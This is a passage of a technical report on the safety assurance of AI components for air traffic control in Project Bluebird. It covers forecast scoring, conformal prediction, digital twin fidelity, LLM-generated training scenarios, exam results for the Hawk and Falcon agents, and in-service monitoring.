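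The team could also use BADA as a benchmark, even though it gives only one trajectory. For the 737's descent time, the Wasserstein distance between BADA's single value and the real ones would be at least 168 seconds, the error in BADA's average, compared with 31.8 seconds for the probabilistic predictor. BADA is a weak benchmark because it does not represent variety, but the comparison shows that the predictor is a large improvement for training AI agents. Whether it is good enough depends on how much an agent's behaviour changes when its simulated traffic is wrong by this amount, which the team could measure by training agents on different versions of that traffic.

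### Scoring forecasts one flight at a time

Predictions that match the traffic as a whole support the predictor's fidelity. To show that its stated uncertainty is accurate, the team has to compare the forecast for each flight with what that flight did. Keane and colleagues propose two measures for this.

The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares a whole forecast distribution with one true value. If *G*(*x*) is the forecast probability of a value of at most *x*, and *y* is the true value, then

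$$\text{CRPS}(G,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(G(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\right)^2dx,$$

where **1**[*x* ≥ *y*] is 0 below the true value and 1 from there upwards. Lower scores are better. Suppose a predictor produces three equally likely descent times of 90, 100 and 110 seconds, and the aircraft takes 105. Between 90 and 100 seconds, *G* is ⅓ and the target is 0. Between 100 and 105, *G* is ⅔ and the target is still 0. Between 105 and 110, *G* is ⅔ and the target is 1. The score is

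$$10\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2+5\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2+5\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\right)^2\approx 1.11+2.22+0.56\approx 3.9\text{ seconds}.$$

A single forecast of 100 seconds would score 5, its absolute error. Forecasts of 99, 100 and 101 seconds would together score about 4.6 because they are too confident, and forecasts of 60, 100 and 140 seconds would together score about 10.6 because they are too vague.

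The CRPS combines errors in the average with errors in the spread, so a poor score doesn't identify the cause. It is also hard to judge by itself. Keane and colleagues would therefore use it for comparisons, for instance through a skill score, which is the proportional improvement over a reference forecast:

$$\text{skill}=1-\frac{\text{CRPS}}{\text{CRPS}_{\text{ref}}}.$$

Their other measure is a calibration curve. For each probability *p*, the predictor gives a value *qᵢ*(*p*) that flight *i* should stay below with that probability. The curve plots how often the *n* flights did so:

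$$C(p)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[y_i\le q_i(p)\right].$$

If the predictor is calibrated, *C*(*p*) equals *p* and the curve is a straight line at 45 degrees. The team wants the range between the predicted 2.5% and 97.5% points to contain the real value 95% of the time. The curve can look perfect even when ranges are too narrow for one airline and too wide for another, because the errors cancel. It also doesn't show how wide the ranges are.

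Forecasters call a narrow range sharp. With lower and upper limits *lᵢ* and *uᵢ*, one measure of sharpness is the average width:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(u_i-l_i).$$

Sharpness does not measure correctness, since a predictor could give a two-second range for every flight and nearly always be wrong. Developers should first check calibration and then prefer the sharpest of the calibrated predictors. Keane and colleagues likewise intend to limit the width of the ranges.

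Keane and colleagues explain how they would calculate the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) and the calibration curve, but give no results for either. The published distances in the table don't show whether a 95% range for a descending 737 contains the true value 95% of the time.

An earlier paper on climbs, *Learning Generative Models for Climbing Aircraft from Radar Data*, gives upper and lower bounds at a 95% confidence level, which contained 97.2% of the test data on average across aircraft types. This is encouraging, but the bounds are cautious by design and should contain more than 95% of the data, because the method takes the most extreme thrust at each level from a region of weights with 95% probability. The paper also reports coverage above 95% for every type, but only on the training data.

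### A perfect match that ignores the flight

Suppose one airline's 737s always take 480 seconds to descend, another's always take 600, and each airline operates half the flights. A model that ignores the airline could pick a descent time at random from past flights. Over many flights, half its times would be 480 seconds and half 600, as in reality, so the KS and Wasserstein distances between the distributions of predicted and actual times would both be zero.

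The model would even be calibrated over the traffic as a whole, because it gives each time a 50% probability and each occurs half the time. But its forecast for any one flight would span two minutes, although the airline's name would have identified the correct time. Its CRPS would be 30 seconds on every flight, while a model that used the airline would score zero.

A worse model could swap the airlines' times, always forecasting 600 seconds for the fast one and 480 for the slow one. Its distances would also be zero, although every forecast would be wrong by two minutes. A test that compares only distributions can't distinguish this model from a perfect one.

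Bluebird's predictor resembles the model that ignores the airline. It draws from past flights of the same aircraft type, and Pepper and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't yet account for differences between individual aircraft. That suits training AI agents, which need varied traffic, but a conflict detector needs a narrower range for the particular 737 on the display. Good distances would therefore be relevant evidence for the twin's present use but weak evidence for using the predictor in a control room.

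### How an error in the spread affects separation

Suppose a predictor forecasts that two aircraft will be 8 nautical miles apart at their closest, at the same level, and the separation minimum is 5. They will infringe the minimum if the true distance is more than 3 nautical miles below the forecast. If the errors follow a normal distribution with an average of zero and a standard deviation *σ*, the probability is

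$$P(\text{infringement})=\Phi\left(\frac{5-8}{\sigma}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a standard deviation of 1 nautical mile, the minimum is three standard deviations away and the probability is 0.13%. With 1.5, it is only two standard deviations away and the probability is 2.3%, about 17 times as high. The predicted distance is the same in both cases, so a test of the average error would not reveal the difference.

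If the predictor states a spread of 1 nautical mile when the true spread is 1.5, its 95% ranges will contain the true distance only about 81% of the time. In 100 independent encounters, the true distance would fall outside the range about 19 times instead of 5, so a calibration curve would show the error quickly. The CRPS is much less useful here because the overconfident predictor's average score would be only about 3% worse than that of a predictor with the right spread, although it understates the risk 17-fold. The error could easily go unnoticed in a safety case that reported only the CRPS.

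The normal distribution is also an assumption. If developers know only that the average is 8 and the standard deviation is 1, the probability of a distance of 5 or less could be as high as 10%. Extreme errors may well be more common than a normal distribution predicts, for instance when a crew mishears a clearance. Checking that 95% ranges hold doesn't test for this, because an infringement would fall outside those ranges. To support a limit of 0.13% directly, with 95% confidence, developers would need about 2,200 independent encounters of this kind without an infringement.

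### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any predictor into ranges with a guaranteed coverage, without assuming a normal distribution. In the simplest version, developers set aside *N* calibration flights that they did not use for training. They calculate an error score for each one, such as the absolute error in descent time, and sort the scores from smallest to largest. For an allowed miss rate *ε*, they pick the score at position

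$$k=\left\lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon)\right\rceil,$$

rounding up to a whole number. The range for a new flight is the prediction plus or minus that score, *s*₍ₖ₎. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) gives the guarantee as

$$P\left(s_{N+1}\le s_{(k)}\right)\ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

With 99 calibration flights and a miss rate of 5%, *k* is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 40 seconds, the range for the next flight is 40 seconds either side of its predicted time. The next flight's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has at least a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest.

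This depends on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration flights and the new flight is equally likely. Exchangeability fails if the calibration flights are all from summer and the new one is in winter, or if an airline has changed its procedures. A morning of unusual winds can also push many flights outside their ranges at once.

The guarantee holds on average over flights, not for each kind of input separately, as *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains. Suppose 97% of flights are 737s and 3% are King Airs. If the ranges contain the true value for 96% of the 737s and only 63% of the King Airs, overall coverage is still 95%.

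Developers can calibrate each group separately, but every group then needs its own data. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) argues for separate calibration for road vehicles, because prediction errors are larger in complex traffic. A 95% range requires at least 19 calibration flights, a 99% range at least 99, and a 99.99% range at least 9,999. With fewer, *k* is larger than *N* and the method cannot give a finite range. The 50 or so King Airs in Bluebird's test set could support a 95% range but not a 99% one.

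Published tests on en route aircraft trajectories are hard to find, so the closest evidence comes from related problems. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) applied conformal calibration to forecasts of vehicle positions. The raw ranges missed their 95% coverage target by a clear margin, and calibration brought coverage close to it. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) used conformal prediction to forecast how controllers would rate their workload. For one participant, the 95% ranges contained most of the ratings but missed several. One participant is too small a sample to show that the guarantee failed, but the misses are a reason to check coverage on new data.

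For a trajectory, the controller needs the range to hold at every moment, not just at one. If developers want 95% confidence over 20 time steps, they can set the miss rate at each step to 0.25%, so that the total can't exceed 5%. This often makes the ranges wider than necessary, since an aircraft that is higher than predicted at one step is usually higher than predicted at the next. Alternatively, they can give each calibration trajectory one score, based on its largest error after scaling the errors at different times. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) compared the two approaches on altitude forecasts with a 95% target. The whole-trajectory score gave 95.3% coverage, while the step-by-step method gave 99.3% because its ranges were too wide.

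### Thirty aircraft at once

A controller is responsible for many aircraft at the same time. If each of 30 aircraft has a calibrated 95% range and their errors are independent, the probability that all 30 ranges hold is

$$0.95^{30}\approx 0.21,$$

or about 21%. On average, one or two aircraft will be outside their ranges at any moment, even though the predictor is working exactly as its developers claim.

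For all 30 ranges to hold at once 95% of the time, each must hold about 99.83% of the time. This is enough even if the errors are related, because 30 miss rates of 0.17% add up to about 5%. With normally distributed errors, each range would have to be about 60% wider than a 95% range, and conformal prediction would need at least 599 calibration flights to produce it. Wind makes the errors unlikely to be independent. Most ranges may hold on an ordinary day, but if the wind forecast is wrong across a whole sector, many may fail together when the controller is already busy.

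## Evidence from simulation, and the testing of AI controllers

Developers can test a trajectory predictor on recorded flights because the recording shows where each aircraft went. An AI agent is harder to test because its clearances change where aircraft fly. If the agent turns a 737 that the real controller left alone, the recording doesn't show where the 737 would have gone after the turn or which aircraft it would have come close to. Developers therefore let the agent control simulated aircraft, and then argue that it would do as well with real ones.

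### What the simulator has to get right

Simulation results support a safety claim only if the simulator is realistic in the respects that affect safety. Suppose an agent clears a 737 to descend through the level of a crossing aircraft with 40 seconds to spare. If simulated crews always begin descending within 10 seconds but real crews sometimes take a minute, the agent could use this manoeuvre thousands of times in the simulator without a loss of separation, and it would still be unsafe. An inaccurate fuel model would not affect the safety claim, though it would matter for a claim that the agent saves fuel.

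An agent that searches for the best plan also tends to choose plans that look good because of the predictor's errors. Suppose it compares 20 plans, each of which would actually keep two aircraft 6 nautical miles apart. The predictor's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 nautical miles. If the agent picks the plan with the largest predicted separation, that prediction will be about 0.9 nautical miles too high on average, even though the predictor is unbiased. A simulator that uses the same predictor would not reveal the error, because the simulated aircraft would pass about 6.9 nautical miles apart, as predicted.

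Project Bluebird has tested its agents on exercises from NATS's training college. Its argument holds only if its digital twin reproduces those exercises and good performance in them is evidence of how the agents would handle real traffic.

### Reproducing the college's exercises

Instructors design each exercise around particular conflicts. If the twin moved the aircraft differently from the college's simulator, a conflict might disappear or an unplanned one might arise, and the agents would take a different exam from the trainees. Property claim P6 is that the twin's copy of the college simulator is accurate enough to prevent this.

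Pepper and colleagues tested the digital twin against logs of 992 runs by trainee controllers, 32 for each of 31 training exercises. For each run, they started the twin from the logged positions, levels and routes, and issued the trainee's clearances at the logged times. Every six seconds of simulated time, they measured how far each aircraft was from its logged position. The mean errors for all 31 exercises were well below the limits instructors had suggested, which were 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally.

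These limits are half the separation minima, but both aircraft in a pair can be in the wrong place. If one is 2.5 nautical miles too far east and the other 2.5 too far west, the distance between them is wrong by 5 nautical miles, the full minimum. The limits preserve the designed conflicts only if most errors are much smaller than the limits allow.

The assurance case calls for the largest error along each trajectory, which can't be determined from the published figure for the 31 exercises because that figure is a mean over all aircraft, radar updates and runs. For example, an aircraft that is present for 15 minutes appears in 150 updates. If it is 5 nautical miles out of place in six of them and exactly right in the rest, its mean error is only 0.2 nautical miles.

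Carvell and colleagues applied the stricter test to the three exams on which the project assessed its agents:

| Exam | Runs compared | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error | Aircraft within the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet | 100% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet | 97.9% |
| 3 | 12 | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet | 92.1% |

The third exam has the smallest mean horizontal error but the most aircraft outside the limits, so the mean horizontal error was no guide to how many aircraft were outside them. The team checked these aircraft by hand and concluded that none of them significantly affected the exercise. Manual checking is reasonable for three exams, but publishing the same percentages for the 31 training exercises would make the evidence for P6 much stronger.

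Trainees issued all the clearances in these comparisons, and the test of the exams left out aircraft that received clearances the twin doesn't yet use. An agent may combine turns and descents in ways that trainees seldom do, and the twin could be less accurate in those cases. The team could check this by running an agent's clearances in the college's own simulator and comparing the results with the twin's.

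Even a perfect copy would not be enough to extend the argument to real traffic. In the college's simulator, an aircraft of a given type always responds to a given clearance in the same way, so an agent can predict its whole flight. The second step therefore depends on the evidence about real aircraft under P7 and P8, and on whether the agent allows for the variation it will meet in real traffic.

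### Traffic scenarios written by language models

An agent that learns by trial and error needs far more practice than 31 exercises can give, and if trained only on those, it might learn just those exercises. The twin can therefore generate its own traffic, and property claim P5 is that this traffic is accurate and realistic enough. *AirTrafficGen* (Gould, De Ath and colleagues, 2025) explains the method. A user describes the traffic in writing, and a large language model chooses each aircraft's route, speed, starting time and levels.

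The model uses a simplified map, which software creates by turning the sector's routes into a network of points 20 nautical miles apart. A fast aircraft moves to the next point at every time step, and a slow one at every second step. Two aircraft "interact" if they occupy the same point at the same time or swap points in one step. The spacing corresponds to two or three minutes of flight and comes from discussions with controllers about when one aircraft becomes relevant to another.

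A program can count interactions on this network, so the basic tests need no human marker. Gould and colleagues used four of them, each on ten artificial sectors:

- For traffic volume, the language model has to place between 2 and 30 aircraft without any interaction.
- For scenario length, it has to keep eight aircraft from interacting for between 12 and 24 time steps.
- For sector complexity, it has to do the same for eight aircraft on routes with between 4 and 14 intersections.
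- For controllability, it has to create exactly the requested number of interacting pairs, from one to five, among ten aircraft.

They scored the first three tests against scenarios generated at random:

$$\text{score}=\max\left(0,\ 1-\frac{\text{mean number of interacting pairs}}{\text{mean number in random scenarios}}\right).$$

With 30 aircraft, random scenarios had an average of 28.4 interacting pairs, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro left 0.9 and OpenAI's GPT-5 left none. Gemini's score for that setting is high, at 0.97, even though it left almost one unwanted interaction per scenario. Keane and colleagues set a stricter standard for the assurance case, a 100% pass rate on the basic tests, because they argue that following the request correctly is both necessary and possible.

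GPT-5 narrowly missed this standard at the first attempt but met it with a feedback loop, in which a program lists the aircraft that break the request and prompts the model to try again. Feedback also corrected one of Gemini's failures with 30 aircraft, where the model had miscalculated when an aircraft would reach the end of its route.

The feedback loop makes the 100% less informative, though. If a program can recognise every wrong scenario, the team can discard them, and the language model's success rate affects only how many attempts are needed. The quality of the scenarios then depends on the program's definition of an interaction, which is coarse. For example, two routes might cross at right angles at one of the points, with one aircraft leaving the crossing just as another, at the same level, sets off towards it from the previous point on the other route. The aircraft never share a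 point or swap points, so the program counts no interaction. But halfway through the step, each is 10 nautical miles from the crossing, and they are about 14 nautical miles apart. This is not dangerous, but it is within the 20 nautical miles at which Gould and colleagues consider two aircraft relevant to each other.

More complicated requests, such as two aircraft in trail with a third crossing their path, are difficult for a program to check. Keane and colleagues want controllers to score the resulting scenarios. They also want to test whether rewording a request changes the result. Gould and colleagues show several successful examples but leave trials with controllers to future work.

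A language model can follow every request and still produce unrealistic traffic if people ask for the wrong things. Real sectors have quiet spells and sudden rushes, and an agent trained only on scenarios with ten aircraft and three interactions has seen neither. Keane and colleagues plan to adjust the requests until the coordinations, routes in use and traffic complexity match real data, then check the match on held-out days or sectors. They have not published results for this part of P5. Unrealistic traffic may still be useful for training an agent, but a team can't use it to estimate the agent's failure rate, because that requires weighting each kind of traffic by how often it occurs.

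### Scoring an agent automatically

Property claim P10 is that the twin's users can assess agents on key performance measures. The twin calculates these while an exercise runs:

| Measure | What it records |
|---|---|
| Loss of separation | Whether any two aircraft came closer than the separation minima |
| Technical safety | Whether aircraft would have stayed apart with no further instructions, even if they had flown differently from the forecast |
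| Coordination compliance | Whether each aircraft left the sector at the agreed level and close enough to the agreed point |
| Airspace excursions | The total time that aircraft spent outside the sector before they were due to leave it |
| Efficiency | Mainly the fuel burned, which the twin estimates with BADA because airlines' fuel data are unavailable |

Loss of separation is the most serious failure but a poor measure of progress, since even a mediocre agent may go a long time without one. Technical safety provides more information. If an agent clears a 737 to descend through another aircraft's level, planning to turn it away in two minutes, the exercise may end without a loss of separation. The technical safety measure should still record a fault, because the two aircraft would come too close if the radio failed before the turn.

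An agent can also do well on one measure at the expense of another. For example, keeping every aircraft low and far apart would be safe but burn a lot of fuel. Keane and colleagues expect agents never to lose separation, and to match experienced controllers in other respects, as judged by a statistical test.

A standard significance test would be too easy for an agent to pass. Suppose the team compares fuel burn in three runs by an agent with three by controllers, and fuel burn varies between runs with a standard deviation of 8%. With so few runs, the difference would be significant in a *t*-test only if it reached about 18%, so an agent that burned 10% more fuel than controllers would usually pass. The team should instead decide how much worse than a controller an agent may be, say 3%, and require evidence that the true difference is smaller than that. A small sample would then make the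 test harder to pass.

These measures also depend on the connection between the agent and the twin, which property claim P9 covers. Each message has to arrive once, unaltered and with the correct time attached, and the agent should respond within one radar update, about six seconds. Slow responses are easy to overlook in a simulator that waits for the agent before it moves the aircraft. One of the project's agents responded too slowly in its first trials, according to the project team's account published by CANSO, the trade association for air navigation service providers. The team concluded that the agent's logic was sound but that it lacked processing power, and planned to make the code run more smoothly in real time. Late clearances would have caused a controller the same trouble whatever the reason for the delay, so the assurance case should include tests of speed too.

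### Machine Basic Training

Trainee controllers at NATS start with a five-month course in which they study theory and control traffic in about 30 simulator exercises. The exercises are set in a fictional sector called Medway, and staff play the pilots. Carvell and colleagues spent a year adapting the course for software agents, holding 15 workshops with controllers and instructors, and named the result Machine Basic Training. Agents can practise on the training exercises as often as they like, but the exams stay hidden until the assessment.

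The college marks trainees in six areas. The machine version of the assessment keeps safety, controlling, planning and coordination, and leaves out communication and human factors. Controlling means using turns, climbs and descents effectively, and planning means anticipating how the traffic will develop.

An assessment consists of three 30-minute exams. An instructor watches each run and writes a report that grades every area on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", with reasons. A certified assessor then reads the reports together and judges each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. A candidate must be satisfactory in every area to pass. There is no fixed pass mark. The assessor may overlook a small, isolated error but is likely to fail a candidate who repeats one.

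To see whether instructors agree with one another, Carvell and colleagues collected 19 runs, some by trainees and some by agents, and had at least seven instructors mark each one independently. The average correlation between two instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. This was far above what the researchers got when they shuffled the marks at random, and instructors were as consistent about agents as about trainees. The researchers call the agreement strong. Moderate would be a fairer word for a correlation of 0.59, and it makes a single instructor's mark rather uncertain. Averaging the marks of *k* instructors would help. By a standard formula, if *r* is the correlation between two of them, the reliability of the average is

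$$\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r},$$

which comes to about 0.91 for seven instructors. Paying seven people to watch each exam would be expensive, but it may be worthwhile when a grade is close to the borderline.

### The trials of January and August 2025

The project put two agents through the assessment in January 2025. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew up from interviews with controllers and from training materials. Falcon describes each aircraft's plan as a series of waypoints and levels, and uses an evolutionary algorithm, which makes many small changes to the plans and keeps those that work better. The developers then revised Hawk, and it took the assessment again in August. The assessors' final judgements were:

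| Assessment | Satisfactory in | Unsatisfactory in |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January | Coordination | Safety, controlling and planning |
| Hawk, January | None | All four areas |
| Hawk, August | Controlling, planning and coordination | Safety |

The written reports explain much of the improvement. In January, three aircraft under Hawk's control missed their exit levels, one by enough to involve two other sectors. The developers gave exit levels higher priority, and in August every aircraft reached its exit level. They also changed Hawk to identify conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, which the assessor noticed. Falcon did well in coordination from the start because its developers had required every plan to meet the exit conditions.

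Neither agent lost separation in the runs that the safety comments describe. Falcon still failed because in several situations it had not ensured that aircraft would stay apart. Hawk's assessor noted one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation. The human marking therefore revealed faults that an automatic count of lost separations would have missed.

Pepper and colleagues describe Hawk as close to a passing grade after the August trial. It was close in the sense that only one of the four areas remained, but that area was safety, the most important and the hardest to satisfy.

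The exams may also not have been fully hidden in August. Carvell and colleagues refer to "the 3 summative exercises used to assess the agents", which suggests that Hawk was tested on the same three both times. Between the two rounds, its developers read detailed reports on its mistakes in the first. The changes to planning suggest that they may have made general improvements, but results on new exams would be better evidence of that. The college has 12 versions for trainees, and Keane and colleagues want agents tested on all of them.

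### What ninety minutes can show

Three runs of 30 minutes give an hour and a half of evidence. By the rule that set the test sizes for the conflict-warning tool, completing them without a loss of separation shows, with 95% confidence, only that the agent loses separation less than twice an hour on average. An agent that lost separation at random, once an hour on average, would be useless in a real sector, yet it would have a 22% chance of completing all three runs without a loss.

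By the same rule, supporting a limit of one loss in 10,000 hours requires 30,000 hours without a loss. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times normal speed, so one computer could simulate that in 25 days. To mark all of it, instructors would need to watch 60,000 half-hour runs. The practical solution is to have the automatic measures score every run and instructors mark a small share, including the runs that the measures rate as borderline. Keane and colleagues suggest setting the measures' weights and thresholds partly by how well the resulting scores match instructors' marks, which would make this division of work easier to defend.

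The 30,000 hours would still support a claim only about simulated traffic. The agent would also need varied scenarios, because repeating three exams 20,000 times would mostly reproduce the same 90 minutes.

### Whether an exam for people suits software

A short exam can work for people because examiners already know a lot about them. A trainee who handles a crossing conflict correctly at flight level 300 will almost certainly recognise the same conflict at 310. The trainee has also spent five months with instructors, and passing the Basic course leads only to more advanced training, not to working alone with real aircraft.

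This background knowledge does not apply to an agent. A learned agent might handle one conflict perfectly but fail when the wind changes by 5 knots or two aircraft are listed in a different order in its input. Marking rules designed for people can also be too lenient. An examiner can reasonably forgive a trainee's isolated slip because it may have been a momentary lapse, but a deterministic program will repeat the slip whenever the same situation arises.

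Some parts of the controller's job are easier for an agent in the simulation. The twin lets an agent send several clearances at once, whereas a controller has to say each one over the radio and wait for the pilot to repeat it. If that takes 10 seconds, the last of five clearances goes out 40 seconds after the first, and an aircraft at 450 knots has flown 5 nautical miles by then. The exam's organisers can also switch off the wind if an agent can't handle it. These simplifications are sensible for early research, but a safety case would have to cover what they leave out.

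Developers could add tests that would be pointless for a person. They could mirror an exercise from east to west and check that the agent's turns are mirrored too. They could also delete a radar update, or repeat an exam a thousand times with slightly different winds and pilot delays. Carvell and colleagues plan to include exercises with varied aircraft behaviour, which the twin already supports.

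The question is most pressing for agents that learn by trial and error. In its case study, TEA Platform describes a hypothetical agent of this kind that has passed Machine Basic Training, and suggests that the exam might need changes because nobody wrote down the agent's rules. Carvell and colleagues report results only for Hawk and Falcon, so the published trials provide no evidence on whether such changes are needed.

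The exam is much better at identifying weak agents than at confirming that an agent is good. An agent that fails for unsafe technique is not ready for anything harder, but a pass shows only that experienced instructors found the agent's technique sound for 90 minutes, in a simplified sector where the aircraft did nothing unexpected.

### Checking an agent's explanations

Instructors can judge planning only if they know the plan. A trainee can explain it aloud, and property claim P11 is that agents can also explain their plans well enough. The twin draws the agent's planned path in colour, marks the points where the agent plans to issue clearances, and circles the other aircraft that influenced the decision. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) examines how controllers judge such techniques for Hawk and Falcon. It starts from the shared working methods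 that controllers use to make sense of an agent's actions.

Keane and colleagues propose asking experts whether the circled aircraft are the ones they would consider relevant. This tests whether the explanation is plausible, but a plausible explanation may still be false. An agent could turn a 737 because of a quirk in its rules while the display circles a nearby aircraft that any controller would worry about. A better test is to remove the circled aircraft and run the agent again. If it gives the same clearance, that aircraft was probably not the reason.

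The paper also proposes counterfactual explanations, which give the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. For example, the agent would not have turned one aircraft if the other had been 1,000 feet higher. The team can easily verify this in the twin by raising the other aircraft 1,000 feet and checking whether the agent still turns the first.

### Trials on live traffic

Richard Cannon, NATS's research lead on Bluebird, told IBTimes UK that the project aimed to run live shadow trials, in which agents control simulated copies of real traffic, before it ended in 2026. Keane and colleagues reported in early 2026 that the team had gained access to a live data stream and was still developing the twin's ability to use it. NATS's project page describes the project's aims but gives no trial results, and the team does not appear to have published any since, so the August 2025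 assessment remains the latest published test of a Bluebird agent against the college's standard.

A shadow trial would test several things that the exams do not. The agent would face traffic that nobody designed, with late updates, out-of-date flight plans and gaps in the radar data. It would have to work in real time and use a weather forecast instead of a reconstruction of the real wind. A team that ran the trial on many days could also see how often the agent and the controller assessed a conflict differently.

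A test in the digital twin would provide much less evidence about the results of the agent's clearances. Suppose the agent turns a simulated 737 by 20 degrees and the controller leaves the real one alone. At 450 knots, the two are about 13 nautical miles apart after five minutes. From the turn onwards, the twin's predictor alone determines the simulated aircraft's path, which can no longer be checked against the real flight. Traffic in neighbouring sectors follows the real data, so it will not react to the agent's aircraft. If the simulated 737 then comes too close to another aircraft at the edge of the sector, the agent may have made a mistake, or a real controller might have moved the other aircraft out of the way.

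In the next, more realistic step, an agent would advise a controller who decides whether to issue each clearance. Real aircraft would then respond to the agent's advice, but only when the controller accepted it.

### One assurance case or two

Keane and colleagues set out to assure the twin separately from its agents, which has good practical benefits. The project had developed five mature agents by January 2026, and with a separate case, the same evidence about the twin can support all of them. That evidence stays valid when developers revise an agent. Faults are also easier to find when each part has its own claims.

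An agent, however, chooses which parts of the simulator it uses, so the accuracy measured on recorded traffic may not apply to it. Suppose the twin mispredicts only turns during a steep descent, which human controllers use in 1% of their clearances. In a test on recorded traffic, the twin would be right for 99% of clearances. An agent that learns in the twin may come to use these turns in 40% of its clearances, perhaps because the error makes them look efficient. The twin would then be right for only 60% of the agent's clearances, although the twin has not changed and the figure in its separate assurance case is still 99%.

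Keane and colleagues are also unsure how to separate the accuracy of synthetic data from the agents that learn from them. Pepper and colleagues leave open whether the two should have separate assurance cases or a joint one. This is harder if an operational agent relies on the digital twin's predictions to choose its clearances, because the twin is then part of the system that controls the aircraft.

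Separate cases are adequate for research, where a misleading result wastes time and money. For operational use, a workable compromise would be to keep the two cases but link them by explicit conditions. The twin's case would specify the clearances and traffic for which the twin is accurate, and how large its errors may be. The agent's case would then have to show that the agent stays within those conditions and keeps aircraft apart even when the twin's errors are largest.

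Developers would also need to test the agent and the twin together. They could recalculate the twin's accuracy for the mix of clearances that each agent issues, and test the agent in a simulator that uses a different trajectory predictor from the one it was trained with. Much worse performance there would suggest that the agent had learned the twin's peculiarities. Developers would have to repeat these tests for every release of the agent, because retraining can change which manoeuvres it tends to use.

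## Evidence after the component enters service

Evidence for an approval comes from a particular period, and it gets weaker as the traffic changes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the predictor of 737 descents gives a level within 500 feet for 97% of 737-800s but only 80% of a newer variant. While the newer variant makes up 5% of descents, the overall figure is about 96%. If airlines replace older aircraft until it makes up 30%, the overall figure falls to about 92%. The provider's claim of 95% is then false, even though the software has not changed.

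Procedures, weather and the way controllers use a tool also change. Controllers may check every prediction against the radar at first but stop after six months without problems, or they may start using a display to judge climbs when its developers tested it only on descents.

A provider's safety assessment must specify what the provider will monitor after the change. The assumptions in the assurance case are a good place to start, because each could stop being true. For example, the provider could compare current traffic with the 2019 recordings every month.

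### Monitoring a predictor while it runs

After a 737's crew receives a clearance to descend, a monitor checks the inputs to the learned prediction before the prediction appears on the controller's display. The monitor compares the time of each radar report with the clock, because at 450 knots a position that is 12 seconds old is 1.5 nautical miles behind the aircraft. It also rejects impossible values, such as a ground speed of 4,500 knots. Engineers can specify and test these checks like any other software.

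The monitor then tests whether the flight is inside the operational design domain, using the stated limits or the hulls around the recorded data. Since an unusual flight can meet every limit, developers may add an out-of-distribution detector, which estimates whether the inputs resemble the training data. A sensitive detector can also flag ordinary flights. If it flags 1% of them at a centre that handles 3,000 a day, controllers lose the learned prediction for 30 flights a day.

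Two minutes later, the radar shows where the aircraft went, and the monitor can compare this with the forecast. A single error means little, so the monitor has to count. Suppose it checks 200 descents a day and the predictor should be more than 500 feet out in 5% of them, or 10 a day. If the errors are independent, chance alone would produce 20 or more on about one day a year. If the error rate doubled, about half of all days would reach 20, so an alarm set at that number would probably sound within a few days. (Errors on the same day share the same wind, so a real alarm would sound more often by chance.)

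A fault that affects one airline is harder to detect from the daily total. If the airline flies 10 of the 200 descents and its error rate jumps from 5% to 50%, the total rises only to about 14 or 15, and on most days the alarm does not go off. The provider would notice the fault quickly if it counted each airline's errors separately, because five errors in ten flights would stand out.

Counting works much less well for rare failures. Suppose a centre has 100 encounters a day and a conflict tool that is allowed to miss up to 1 in 10,000. At that limit, the tool misses one encounter every 100 days. If it became ten times worse, it would miss one every ten days, and the provider would learn of each miss only if a controller noticed and reported it. Several months could pass before anyone was confident that the tool had changed, so the provider has to rely on the checks on inputs for early warning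 of these failures.

When a check fails, the system can warn the controller, remove the prediction or fall back to BADA. The fallback needs its own evidence, because an unusual wind that triggers it may also make BADA inaccurate. The switch may suddenly move the predicted level by several hundred feet, so the display should show which predictor is in use. A bad wind forecast could trigger the fallback for thirty aircraft in the same minute, so developers should test the switch with a full sector of traffic as well as with one aircraft.

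### Assurance measures and dynamic assurance cases

Error counts describe past flights, but a controller needs to know whether to trust the prediction on the display now. Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, propose that the system calculate, during operation, the probability that it has a required property. They call this probability an assurance measure. Their example is an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway in a commercial flight simulator, rather than an ATM system.

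A neural network with about 100 layers and more than two million parameters uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate how far the nose wheel is from the runway's centreline and how far the aircraft's heading is off. A conventional steering program uses these estimates to keep the aircraft straight. The nose wheel must stay within 2 metres of the centreline, a limit the researchers' industrial partners set after consulting professional pilots.

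A separate probabilistic model, called a dynamic Bayesian network, estimates the aircraft's true offset. It combines the camera image, the neural network's estimates, the offset a moment earlier and the result of a test for unusual images. The model divides the width of the runway into nine bands, seven of which are within 2 metres of the centreline. The assurance measure at time *t* is the total probability of those seven:

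$$A_t=\sum_{k=1}^{7}P(\text{band }k\mid\text{observations up to time }t).$$

The model can also forecast the measure beyond the latest image, which would give the aircraft time to slow down or stop before it strayed.

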